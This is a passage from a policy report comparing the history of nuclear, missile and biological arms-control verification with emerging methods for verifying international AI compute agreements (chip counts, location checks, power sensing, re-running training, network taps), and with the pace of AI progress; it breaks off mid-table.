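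That year the agency's staff began a reform programme and separated the measures the agency could adopt under its existing powers from those that needed new consent from each state. The board approved the first group, which included taking wipe samples in declared plants, in 1995. For the second group, governments negotiated a standard text, the Model Additional Protocol, which the board adopted in May 1997, about six years after the discoveries in Iraq. If the staff had kept all the proposals in one package, the wipe samples would have had to wait for the protocol negotiations to finish.

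A state that accepts the protocol must also report places that hold no nuclear material, such as factories making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. The host may shield commercial secrets but must still help the inspectors answer their question.

About 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force. But it is voluntary, and the holdouts have included Brazil, Argentina and Egypt. Iran applied it only provisionally and stopped in 2021. Inspectors therefore learn most about states that are willing to be examined, which is useful but doesn't solve the problem in Iraq, where the state hid its weapons program.

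### Fifty-four years of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A party that suspects another of breaking it can consult the other parties or complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. The Carnegie Endowment says the convention "essentially functions as a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

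The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it on an enormous scale by expanding its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military cause.

In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) appointed experts to examine possible checks. Over the next two years, the experts assessed 21 measures, from declarations to inspections. A BWC Special Conference (1994) found their report "a good basis" for further work. It also noted their concern about the effects on science and industry, and that they had left open which agents to cover and in what quantities.

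A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors can look for a missing amount. This is harder with biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, in the same kind of vessel used to make vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore bans material according to its purpose, and allows the same microbes for medicine and defence. An inspector has to judge what a laboratory intends, which can't be determined with a seismometer or a wipe sample.

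Negotiators worked on a protocol from 1995. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) has square brackets around words that delegations hadn't agreed, including the deadline for first declarations, the organisation that would receive them, and even the word "verification" in the protocol's name. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text. It argued that the proposed visits would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. That December it tried to end the negotiators' mandate, weeks after letters containing anthrax had killed five people in America.

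Formal discussion of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention stopped for about 20 years. In 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention. Verification was one of its seven topics, all of which required consensus. The United States then seemed to change course in September 2025, when Trump promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Kremlin's spokesman praised the idea, according to Responsible Statecraft. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that software can help members compare information but can't create a verification regime they haven't agreed to.

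The group missed its target of finishing in 2025. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), published on the analyst Richard Guthrie's website CBW Events, reports that in February 2026 delegates clearly agreed that a further working group should study verification, but disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted to confine it to the articles that ban weapons and require their destruction, while others wanted it to cover every provision, including the one on sharing biology for peaceful use. They also disagreed over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which some states consider pointless because they think only binding checks can work.

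The latest result came on 21 August 2026, when a Dutch diplomat proposed describing the study topics in terms close to the convention's own first article, and nobody objected. Delegates had by then agreed 93.5 per cent of the whole report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But none of that text counts unless they accept the whole report. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and a dispute over export controls on biological equipment is unresolved. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

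Success in December would still not lead to inspections. The BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends only that the next group develop measures and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, or to a special conference if the parties call one earlier.

### What moved monitoring and what blocked it

| Factor | Missile treaties | Nuclear safeguards | Biological convention |
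|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Little effect on the move to inspectors | Iraq's hidden programme started the reform | Sverdlovsk and the anthrax letters brought no inspections |
| Change of leader | Gorbachev opened the sites, Putin later closed them | Little effect | George W. Bush's government rejected the protocol |
| Standing body | Commissions settled details until Russia stopped attending | The IAEA designed and ran the new checks | Three staff from 2006, with a fourth post until 2027 |
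| Better or cheaper tools | Satellites made the 1972 limits possible | Wipe samples revealed undeclared work | No tool reliably separates weapons work from medicine |
| Commercial secrecy | Minor beside military secrecy | Narrowed the 1971 rules, then managed through shielding | A main American objection in 2001 |
| Decision rule | Either country can block | The board can vote, and each state chooses whether to accept the protocol | Any party can block |

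Both the nuclear and the biological agreements had scandals, but only the nuclear one led to inspectors with new powers. The difference seems to be which institutions already existed. In 1991 the IAEA had inspectors, laboratories, a budget and a board that could act by majority. The biological convention had none of these, so each scandal led to another conference. The 2025 draft would raise the convention's staff to seven, while the chemical weapons organisation in The Hague has about 100 inspectors.

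The biology is also harder to check, so a bigger secretariat might not have been enough. Both explanations fit the record, and one convention isn't enough to tell them apart. In the convention's defence, Guthrie fairly points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)).

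### Scoring 31 agreements

In *Trust but Quantify* (2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre scored verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, based on six features. They gave the most weight to the number of compliance mechanisms and the depth of access (2.0 each), followed by how automatically inspections start and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5 each). Independent inspectors and protection for national technical means counted for less.

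| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the biological convention is an exception. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the outliers better than danger does. In their view, Washington and Moscow built strong verification because each had equal reason and ability to demand it from the other, while treaties with many members tend to be weaker. The Iran deal fits this explanation only partly, because it had several parties but the inspections applied to only one of them.

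These scores depend on weights the researchers chose themselves, though they provide a tool that lets readers try others. The 40-point gap between START I and the biological convention would probably remain under any sensible weights, but the five-point gap between START I and the INF Treaty might not. The work came out of a two-day research sprint, so it is a first attempt. Each agreement also gets only one score, so New START has 56.84 both for 2012, when inspectors were counting warheads, and for 2024, when there were no inspections at all. The scale measures how much verification a text provides for, not whether verification is growing.

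### Starting with the willing

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, offer a way around the consensus problem. In their model, states want different amounts of cooperation. If the keenest states start alone and admit others in order of keenness, cooperation can be deeper at every stage than if all the states join at the beginning.

Here is how this could work, with invented numbers. Suppose five states would accept at most 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 inspections a year. If all five negotiate by consensus, they agree on none. If the two most willing states start alone, they can agree on 15. Now suppose membership brings a benefit, such as easier trade in sensitive equipment, that raises an outsider's maximum by five inspections for every member after the first. With two members, the third state's maximum rises from 10 to 15, so it joins.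 With three members, the fourth state's maximum rises from 5 to 15, and with four, the fifth's rises from 0 to 15. All five end up accepting 15 inspections a year.

The result depends on newcomers accepting the existing rule. If they could renegotiate the number when they joined, they would bargain it down. The Additional Protocol protects against this because each state signs up to a standard text, which a reluctant latecomer can't weaken for the others. The biological weapons negotiators instead gave every party a veto from the first day.

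But the states most willing to accept inspections may not be the ones that matter. A group of governments happy to open their laboratories would learn little about the laboratories that worry them. The missile treaties also started small, but with the two countries that had most of the weapons, and that group has never grown. Trump wants to add China to an agreement that is already demanding, and China would gain nothing from joining that would make up for the inspections.

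### The agreements that never existed

A success rate calculated from treaties leaves out proposals with weak initial verification that governments discussed but never signed. For example, the strategic freeze proposed in 1964 failed, and the proposed ban on producing fissile material for bombs still has no agreed text, so neither can be among Uppsala's 31 agreements.

Suppose governments propose 40 weakly verified agreements, sign 20 and later strengthen 10. Half of the agreements in the treaty record were then strengthened, but a new proposal has only a one in four chance of being signed and later strengthened. A government that has already signed should use the first figure, and one that is still deciding whether to negotiate should use the second.

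The signed treaties are also a biased sample. States that get on well enough to sign are more likely to agree on inspectors later, so the weak first step may have done little to bring about stronger verification. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a related argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), that states comply with most treaties partly because most treaties ask for little that the signatories wouldn't have done anyway.

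Verification that stays weak isn't always a failure. The Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, has the lowest score in the table, but no country seems to want to put them there.

### Early signs

The signs below come from a few well-known cases, and nobody has tested them on a new set of agreements. Changes of leader matter a great deal and are almost impossible to forecast, but a government can observe whether anyone is preparing the tools and rules that a new leader could use. Seismologists had been doing this work for a decade when Gorbachev opened the Soviet test sites.

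The staff's powers and the consequences of delay are probably the most informative signs, because both are visible within a year or two of signing.

| What to look at | Monitoring is likely to strengthen if | Monitoring is likely to stay weak if |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A permanent body has inspectors, a budget and power to adopt some methods itself | A small secretariat mainly organises meetings |
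| Cost of delay | The state that must open up gets something it wants only afterwards, as Iran did in 2016 | Influential groups on both sides of the debate prefer delay, as with the 150-kiloton test limit |
| Technical work | Specialists from rival countries run joint trials with real equipment | Experts write reports that nobody has the money to follow up |
| Decision rule | Willing states can go ahead, and latecomers accept the same text | One state can stop everybody |
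| Secrets | The parties have agreed how to hide what inspectors needn't see, as with covered warheads | Governments cite secrecy without proposing a way to protect it |
| First accusation | The parties exchange data and settle it in private | The charge stays public and unresolved for years |
| Use of rights | Inspections happen on a routine schedule | A state must accuse another to start one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that such challenges go unused when the suspect has a powerful patron |
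| Drafts | Unagreed words concern numbers and dates | Unagreed words include "verification" or "legally binding" |
| Bad relations | Each state's own sensors can still check the main limit | All checking stops when one government closes its gates |

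## Choosing what an AI agreement could check now and later

Joint tests of real equipment by specialists from rival countries are an early sign that monitoring will strengthen. Such tests have hardly begun for AI. But researchers tested several tools on working chips in 2026, and their results help show which checks a first agreement could use immediately and which would have to wait.

### Declared and undeclared computing

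The most detailed study of the problem is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, published by RAND, an American research institute. It looks at rules for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, and distinguishes computing that a state declares from computing that it doesn't.

To check declared computing, other states need to know that a model came from the training run described and meets the rules' requirements, such as passing a safety test. To rule out undeclared computing, they need to know that known data centres did only the computing that was declared, and that there are no hidden data centres or scattered stocks of chips. The IAEA's inspections in Iraq before 1991 covered only what the state had declared.

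Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence independently. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably circumvent the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that use people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. The paper has not had formal peer review, and it rests on earlier literature, analysis and 18 expert interviews, with no tests of its own.

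| Method | Which computing it checks | Position in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Declared | Ready once domestic law makes companies report | Cannot show what a state left out |
| Data-centre visits and chip counts | Known sites | Ready once the host agrees | Show which chips are there, but not what they compute |
| Satellite images and power records | Hidden sites | Ready | Likely to miss small or disguised sites |
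| Whistleblowers and interviews | All | Ready | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | All | In use | Hard for third parties to check |
| Chip location checks | Chips that have moved | Demonstrated, with a commercial version in development | Work only on chips that are installed and online |
| Power sensors | Undeclared work at known sites | Tested on single chips | Depend on honest sample recordings |
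| Re-running declared work | Declared | Pilot on one rack | Needs machines that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Known sites | Designs, and a pilot on one rack | Nobody has tested them at full scale |
| Chips that attest to their own use | Known sites | Some features on sale | A state may not trust a rival's chips |

### What inspectors could do at once

Suppose a government declares that a cluster of 10,000 chips spent 100 days on one training run and did nothing else. That is 24 million chip-hours. The most practical guide to a visit comes from a paper about American export controls, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* by Avellar and Grunewald (2026). In outline, the visit would go like this:

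1. The operator sends a list of serial numbers, a map of the server racks and the delivery records in advance.
2. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and check that the machines work.
3. They compare the total with the declaration and with other records of where the chips went.
4. They take dated photographs and write up any differences.

If 5 per cent of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 per cent are missing, the chance is 45 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95 per cent.

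If inspectors instead find 12,000 chips, the state has to account for 4.8 million chip-hours. A matching count limits how much computing the chips could have done, but it doesn't show what they computed. A site with 1,000 chips would need almost three years for the same run, so inspectors could exclude small sites from closer checking, provided those sites weren't working together.

Hosts can deceive inspectors during a visit. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the men showed inspectors replica servers in place of equipment that had already left. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the machines run. The two rate visits as established and highly effective, but costly and invasive. Video inspections are cheaper, but they are easier to fake now that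 software can generate convincing video in real time.

Another option is to name a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to an agreed office. Nobody has used this yet, but it needs no new technology. It would not disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace faulty chips.

Inspectors could interview engineers and schedulers separately and look for contradictions that suggest someone used the cluster for something else. A secret run also needs people to build and operate it, and any of them might report it. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a year, the chance that somebody does is 40 per cent with ten people and over 99 per cent with a hundred. In practice their choices wouldn't be independent, because a government that frightens one engineer probably frightens the rest.

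The US Senate has already passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling. Informants would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, and the government would have to open a secure reporting site within 120 days of the bill becoming law, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A Chinese engineer who told an international body about a Chinese government project would face much greater danger than these informants.

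Declarations look like the easiest method, but each government needs information to declare. No federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, and in China several agencies share the oversight. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

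Governments could look for hidden data centres using satellites, power records and spies. A facility with the computing power of about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips is large enough to detect, but that figure comes from a single analysis. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that it does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that researchers have barely studied active concealment. A state could also spread a run over several smaller sites. For this reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants an international halt to advanced AI development. Few companies can make the chips, so governments can monitor the supply more easily than they can monitor every warehouse with a large power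 line.

### Finding out where a chip is

Location checks rely on the limited speed of signals. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the trip there and back takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. With several servers, the verifier can narrow down the area. A slow reply proves less, because the network may be slow.

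Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such a service, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. The method can't detect chips in a warehouse or on a ship. An operator might also manipulate the timing, take over a server or steal a chip's key.

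MIRI's researchers regard a stolen key as the main security problem, since whoever has it can reply in the chip's place from anywhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes addressing this with tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The maker would test each chip before sale and record the result, and the servers would later have the chip repeat the test. The reply would then have to match that particular chip as well as arrive in time.

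The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported advanced chips by law. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring location checks. The Chip Security Act, as introduced that May, would make them compulsory within 180 days of enactment, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If the act becomes law by the end of 2026 with its original deadline, the checks would be due around the middle of 2027.

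The act would let Washington locate exported American chips but give Beijing no information about chips in the United States. China already distrusts the idea. It rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). The technology may therefore be ready before the two governments can agree to use it on each other.

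### What power sensors can tell

Location checks and chip counts don't show what the chips are doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson tried to determine this from outside the chip by clamping a probe around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of its electric current.

The verifier first records the chip doing only permitted work. In Kimpson's test, this was idling and inference (running a finished model to answer questions). A program learns the patterns in five-second windows of these recordings, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier then monitors the chip continuously, and the program raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows don't fit those patterns.

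Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training inside permitted work. The monitor detected all of them, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In a separate test, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways.

Two earlier programs, which learned from examples of training, reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. They caught only 43 to 88 per cent of training hidden by some disguises that were new to them, although a second test brought one team's rate back to at least 98 per cent. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports 100 per cent accuracy from chips' own readings when the work is not disguised and the program has seen that type of chip before, but lower accuracy on new types of chip.

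These are good results for a laboratory, but they come from one chip running a small model, and the operator in the test did not adapt to the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would also produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once. But chips running the same permitted job might also raise false alarms together, and a test on one chip can't show whether they do.

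The sample recordings are another weak point. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator slips training into the recordings, the monitor may miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

To check the claim that a cluster ran only its declared training run, the recordings of permitted work would have to include training. Kimpson found that including training in the recordings can make the monitor classify other training as normal. As tested, the method suits a claim that a cluster is doing no training. Nobody has yet shown that it can distinguish one training run from another.

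A meter on a whole data centre would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. During training, thousands of chips work in step, so the building's power use should rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a way to find this rhythm and estimates what hiding it would cost an operator. But the paper's power readings come from a mathematical model, so the method still needs a trial at a real site.

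### Re-running the declared work

To check the declared training run itself, the verifier can repeat parts of it. Repeating the whole run would not help, even if somebody paid for it. Two honest runs that start from different random numbers end in different models, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, so there is no single correct answer to compare with. A short stretch from a known starting point, by contrast, comes out almost the same each time. A check could proceed as follows:

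1. Before the run, the operator gives the verifier a hash of its code, its data and the model's starting state. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes it. The verifier learns nothing about the contents, but the operator can't swap them later unnoticed.
2. During the run, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model and hands over its hash.
3. The verifier picks a few stretches at random. The operator brings the matching snapshots and data to a small cluster that both sides have inspected and that lets no secrets out.
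4. That cluster repeats each stretch and compares the result with the next snapshot.
5. The verifier estimates how many chip-hours the run needed and compares this with the 24 million that the cluster had available.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured the small numerical errors that appear when a different device repeats a stretch of training. The errors stayed well within tolerance but grew with the length of the stretch. Shorter stretches give a cleaner comparison but require more frequent hashing.

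The verifier needs to check only a small sample of the records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. This figure comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026).

The last step is less certain, because clusters never reach their theoretical speed. Suppose the verifier believes that the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed, so that the declared run would account for all 24 million chip-hours. If they really ran at 50 per cent, the run needed only 19.2 million, leaving 4.8 million for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's best possible efficiency as an open research problem.

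The most precise re-running results so far are for inference. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compare a model's answers with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random numbers, which leaves the operator little room to deviate. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicts the exact outputs on four types of Nvidia chip, so the check is pass or fail. Predicting outputs for different chips helps because the trusted cluster may not have the same chips as the site it checks.

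### Taps and chips that report on themselves

Re-running shows that the declared work was real, and a network tap would help show that the cluster did no other useful work. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing one where data enters and leaves a data centre. It removes the parts of each message that could carry hidden information, calculates a hash of the rest and sends only the hash to the verifier. A splitter in the optical cable lets the operator see exactly what the verifier receives. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator must supply the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the declared work accounts for it.

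In the example, an undeclared model could still be created inside the cluster, but the operator would struggle to send it out through the cables without leaving evidence. The building would also need guards, because a person could carry a drive out the door. The design focuses on data centres that serve customers. It does not yet include taps between the chips, which would monitor training directly. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

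Chips could also produce the evidence. The maker would give each chip a secret key and design it to start only with approved software. That software would log the programs and data the chip loads, and the chip would sign the log. The verifier would check the signatures and compare the logs with the hashes from the declaration. Nvidia already sells chips with a protected area that runs approved code hidden from the owner, a feature it calls Confidential Computing.

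Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But it also requires the most trust, because a state would depend on a rival's chip designers and factories, and neither side can reliably prove that a finished chip contains nothing extra. Existing chips may also be too easy for a well-funded government to break into, so operators might have to replace them. Taps and sensors avoid these problems because the two sides can build them together and add them to chips already in use.

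### Where the overviews differ

The MIRI and RAND papers belong to a small literature that also includes an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The three agree on many points, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share authors. Aaron Scher of MIRI also worked on the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the RAND paper.

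These sources differ most on what governments could verify today. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do it very soon. Most of their methods need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology, and inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Harack and colleagues say that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. RAND's paper gives no date for progress, which it says depends on research.

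The reports seem to differ more about how much access governments will grant than about the tools. MIRI's assumes strong political will. Oxford's deliberately assumes that an agreement might cover secret military and intelligence work, and that states will insist on protecting those secrets. Inspectors with wide access are then unacceptable, and verification has to wait for special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. If a first agreement left out military sites, Oxford's view of what can be verified today might be less pessimistic, but the agreement would miss some of the computing that worries governments most.

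Oxford's report is still more pessimistic about AI in weapons, predicting only limited verification even after five years. That would make it hard to verify the one specific promise Bessent reported from the November summit, to keep humans involved in major military operations.

The newest report, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues, has authors from both countries. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published it on 24 November 2026. The report sorts methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. Judging by the names, inspections and audits belong with oversight, hashes and re-running with proof, and monitoring devices in data centres with infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and call for more testing and for talks with governments and companies.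 Their paper is more cautious than the other three, but it matters that Chinese and American researchers could agree on a text.

Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risk, is more doubtful. He expects a disaster to push Trump and Xi towards an emergency agreement, but he told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today. Checking a halt across a whole country is much harder than checking one declared cluster, because the halt includes every hidden site. Harris and MIRI could therefore both be right.

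*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an earlier study of the nuclear record, recommends preparing for this gap by first building an incomplete system, with the legal powers and precedents that would let governments complete it quickly once they wanted to. By this standard, the chip counts and visits available now are worth having even where they prove little, because they would give inspectors a reason to be on site when better instruments arrive.

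### Pilots, money and the July letter

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", created a new audience for verification research. In response, the hardware engineering firm Amodo published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, which lists claims that such tools might check, for example that a set of chips is doing only inference or that training follows agreed code and data. The firm wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one.

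Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' re-running method on a rack of H200 chips. It also hosted the chip that Kimpson tested. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. The hardware layers lack this kind of evidence, and tests run only by a pilot's builders give little evidence of how it would hold up against a state.

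In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one type of monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Two years later, the public projects are still working with a few racks. The estimate assumed a serious effort, so the delay is stronger evidence of too little investment than of a device that can't work.

Government budgets for AI testing are small. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has $15 million a year and Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin. Both budgets are mainly for testing models, so they are only a rough guide to what governments might spend on monitoring equipment. Running a worldwide network of location servers is estimated to cost up to $12.5 million a year, nearly as much as the American centre's whole budget, although chip makers could pay for it.

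The letter has some support from people who doubt its main aim. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, aren't certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues still recommend faster work on verification, one of seven areas where they think the government should act now. They argue that without preparation, the kind of pacing they would favour will be impossible if it becomes necessary.

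## Comparing the pace of AI with the pace of verification tools

Engineers are still testing AI verification tools on single chips and a few racks, while AI models improve every few months. A limit that governments agree to today could become much less effective before anyone can properly check compliance.

### How fast the models improve

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the pace of AI. It gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

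An older set of tasks gave 165 days. The newer set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 per cent. The measured pace therefore depends a good deal on the choice of tasks.

METR has also had trouble finding tasks hard enough for the best models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build much longer ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its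 staff found none of the designs useful. Progress is faster in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

A second measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

From August to October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. It warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real gain.

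Data from everyday work give lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, when it reached 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time therefore at least doubled in seven months, which is compatible with METR's trend or with a slower one. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that, at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

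The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the opposite view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to exist in 2027 that a company would choose over its entire human research staff, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They moved their forecast earlier largely because of METR's findings at Anthropic.

### How long the tools would take

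The most detailed estimates come from Scher and Thiergart, who in November 2024 judged how long each tool would take to design and put into use.

| Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of AI chips and their locations | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored gates at data centres | Under 2 years |
| Sensors for power use and network traffic | 1 to 3 years |
| Location checks by message timing | 2 to 4 years |
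| Re-running parts of a training run | 1 to 5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | 1 to 6 years |
| Secure monitoring device attached to each chip | 2 to 5 years |

Scher and Thiergart describe these as quick estimates and have low confidence in most of them. They call their assumptions very optimistic, including political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No government has made such an effort.

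In the other two published estimates, Harack and colleagues give five years for rules on data-centre computing, and Cankaya and colleagues give a few months for a demonstration network tap. Such a tap would be far from a device that can resist a state.

At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 48-fold in two years. At the older rate of 165 days, it would grow about 21-fold. Either figure somewhat exaggerates how far a two-year project to build verification tools would fall behind, because a device that counts chip-hours works equally well whether the chips are training a weak model or a strong one. Faster progress hurts verification mainly by making each chip-hour more valuable and by helping people attack the tools.

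The second problem has already appeared in ordinary software. Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Verification tools also depend on cryptography, such as the secret keys in location checks. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that eight technology companies and the US government are urging a rapid move to new encryption methods after recent advances in breaking existing ones. The White House says these discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat. But a government that installs monitoring devices for ten years of use should make sure it can replace their cryptography.

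Installation also takes time. Scher and Thiergart thought sensors for the few million advanced chips then in use might take many months or a couple of years to manufacture. They also expected features built into new chips to spread slowly. Such features may spread faster now, because the computing capacity that manufacturers add each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If that continued and nobody retired any chips, chips less than a year old would always supply about 60 per cent of total capacity. Three years after a new feature was introduced, chips that predate it would supply only about 6 per cent.

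However, the old chips would still exist. That 6 per cent would equal all of today's capacity, and better algorithms would let a cheat do much more with it.

### What a fixed limit is worth after three years

Suppose an agreement limits each training run to a fixed amount of compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of r each year. After t years, a run just under the limit can achieve what would have required r^t times as much compute when the agreement began.

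| Improvement per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the limit allows 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
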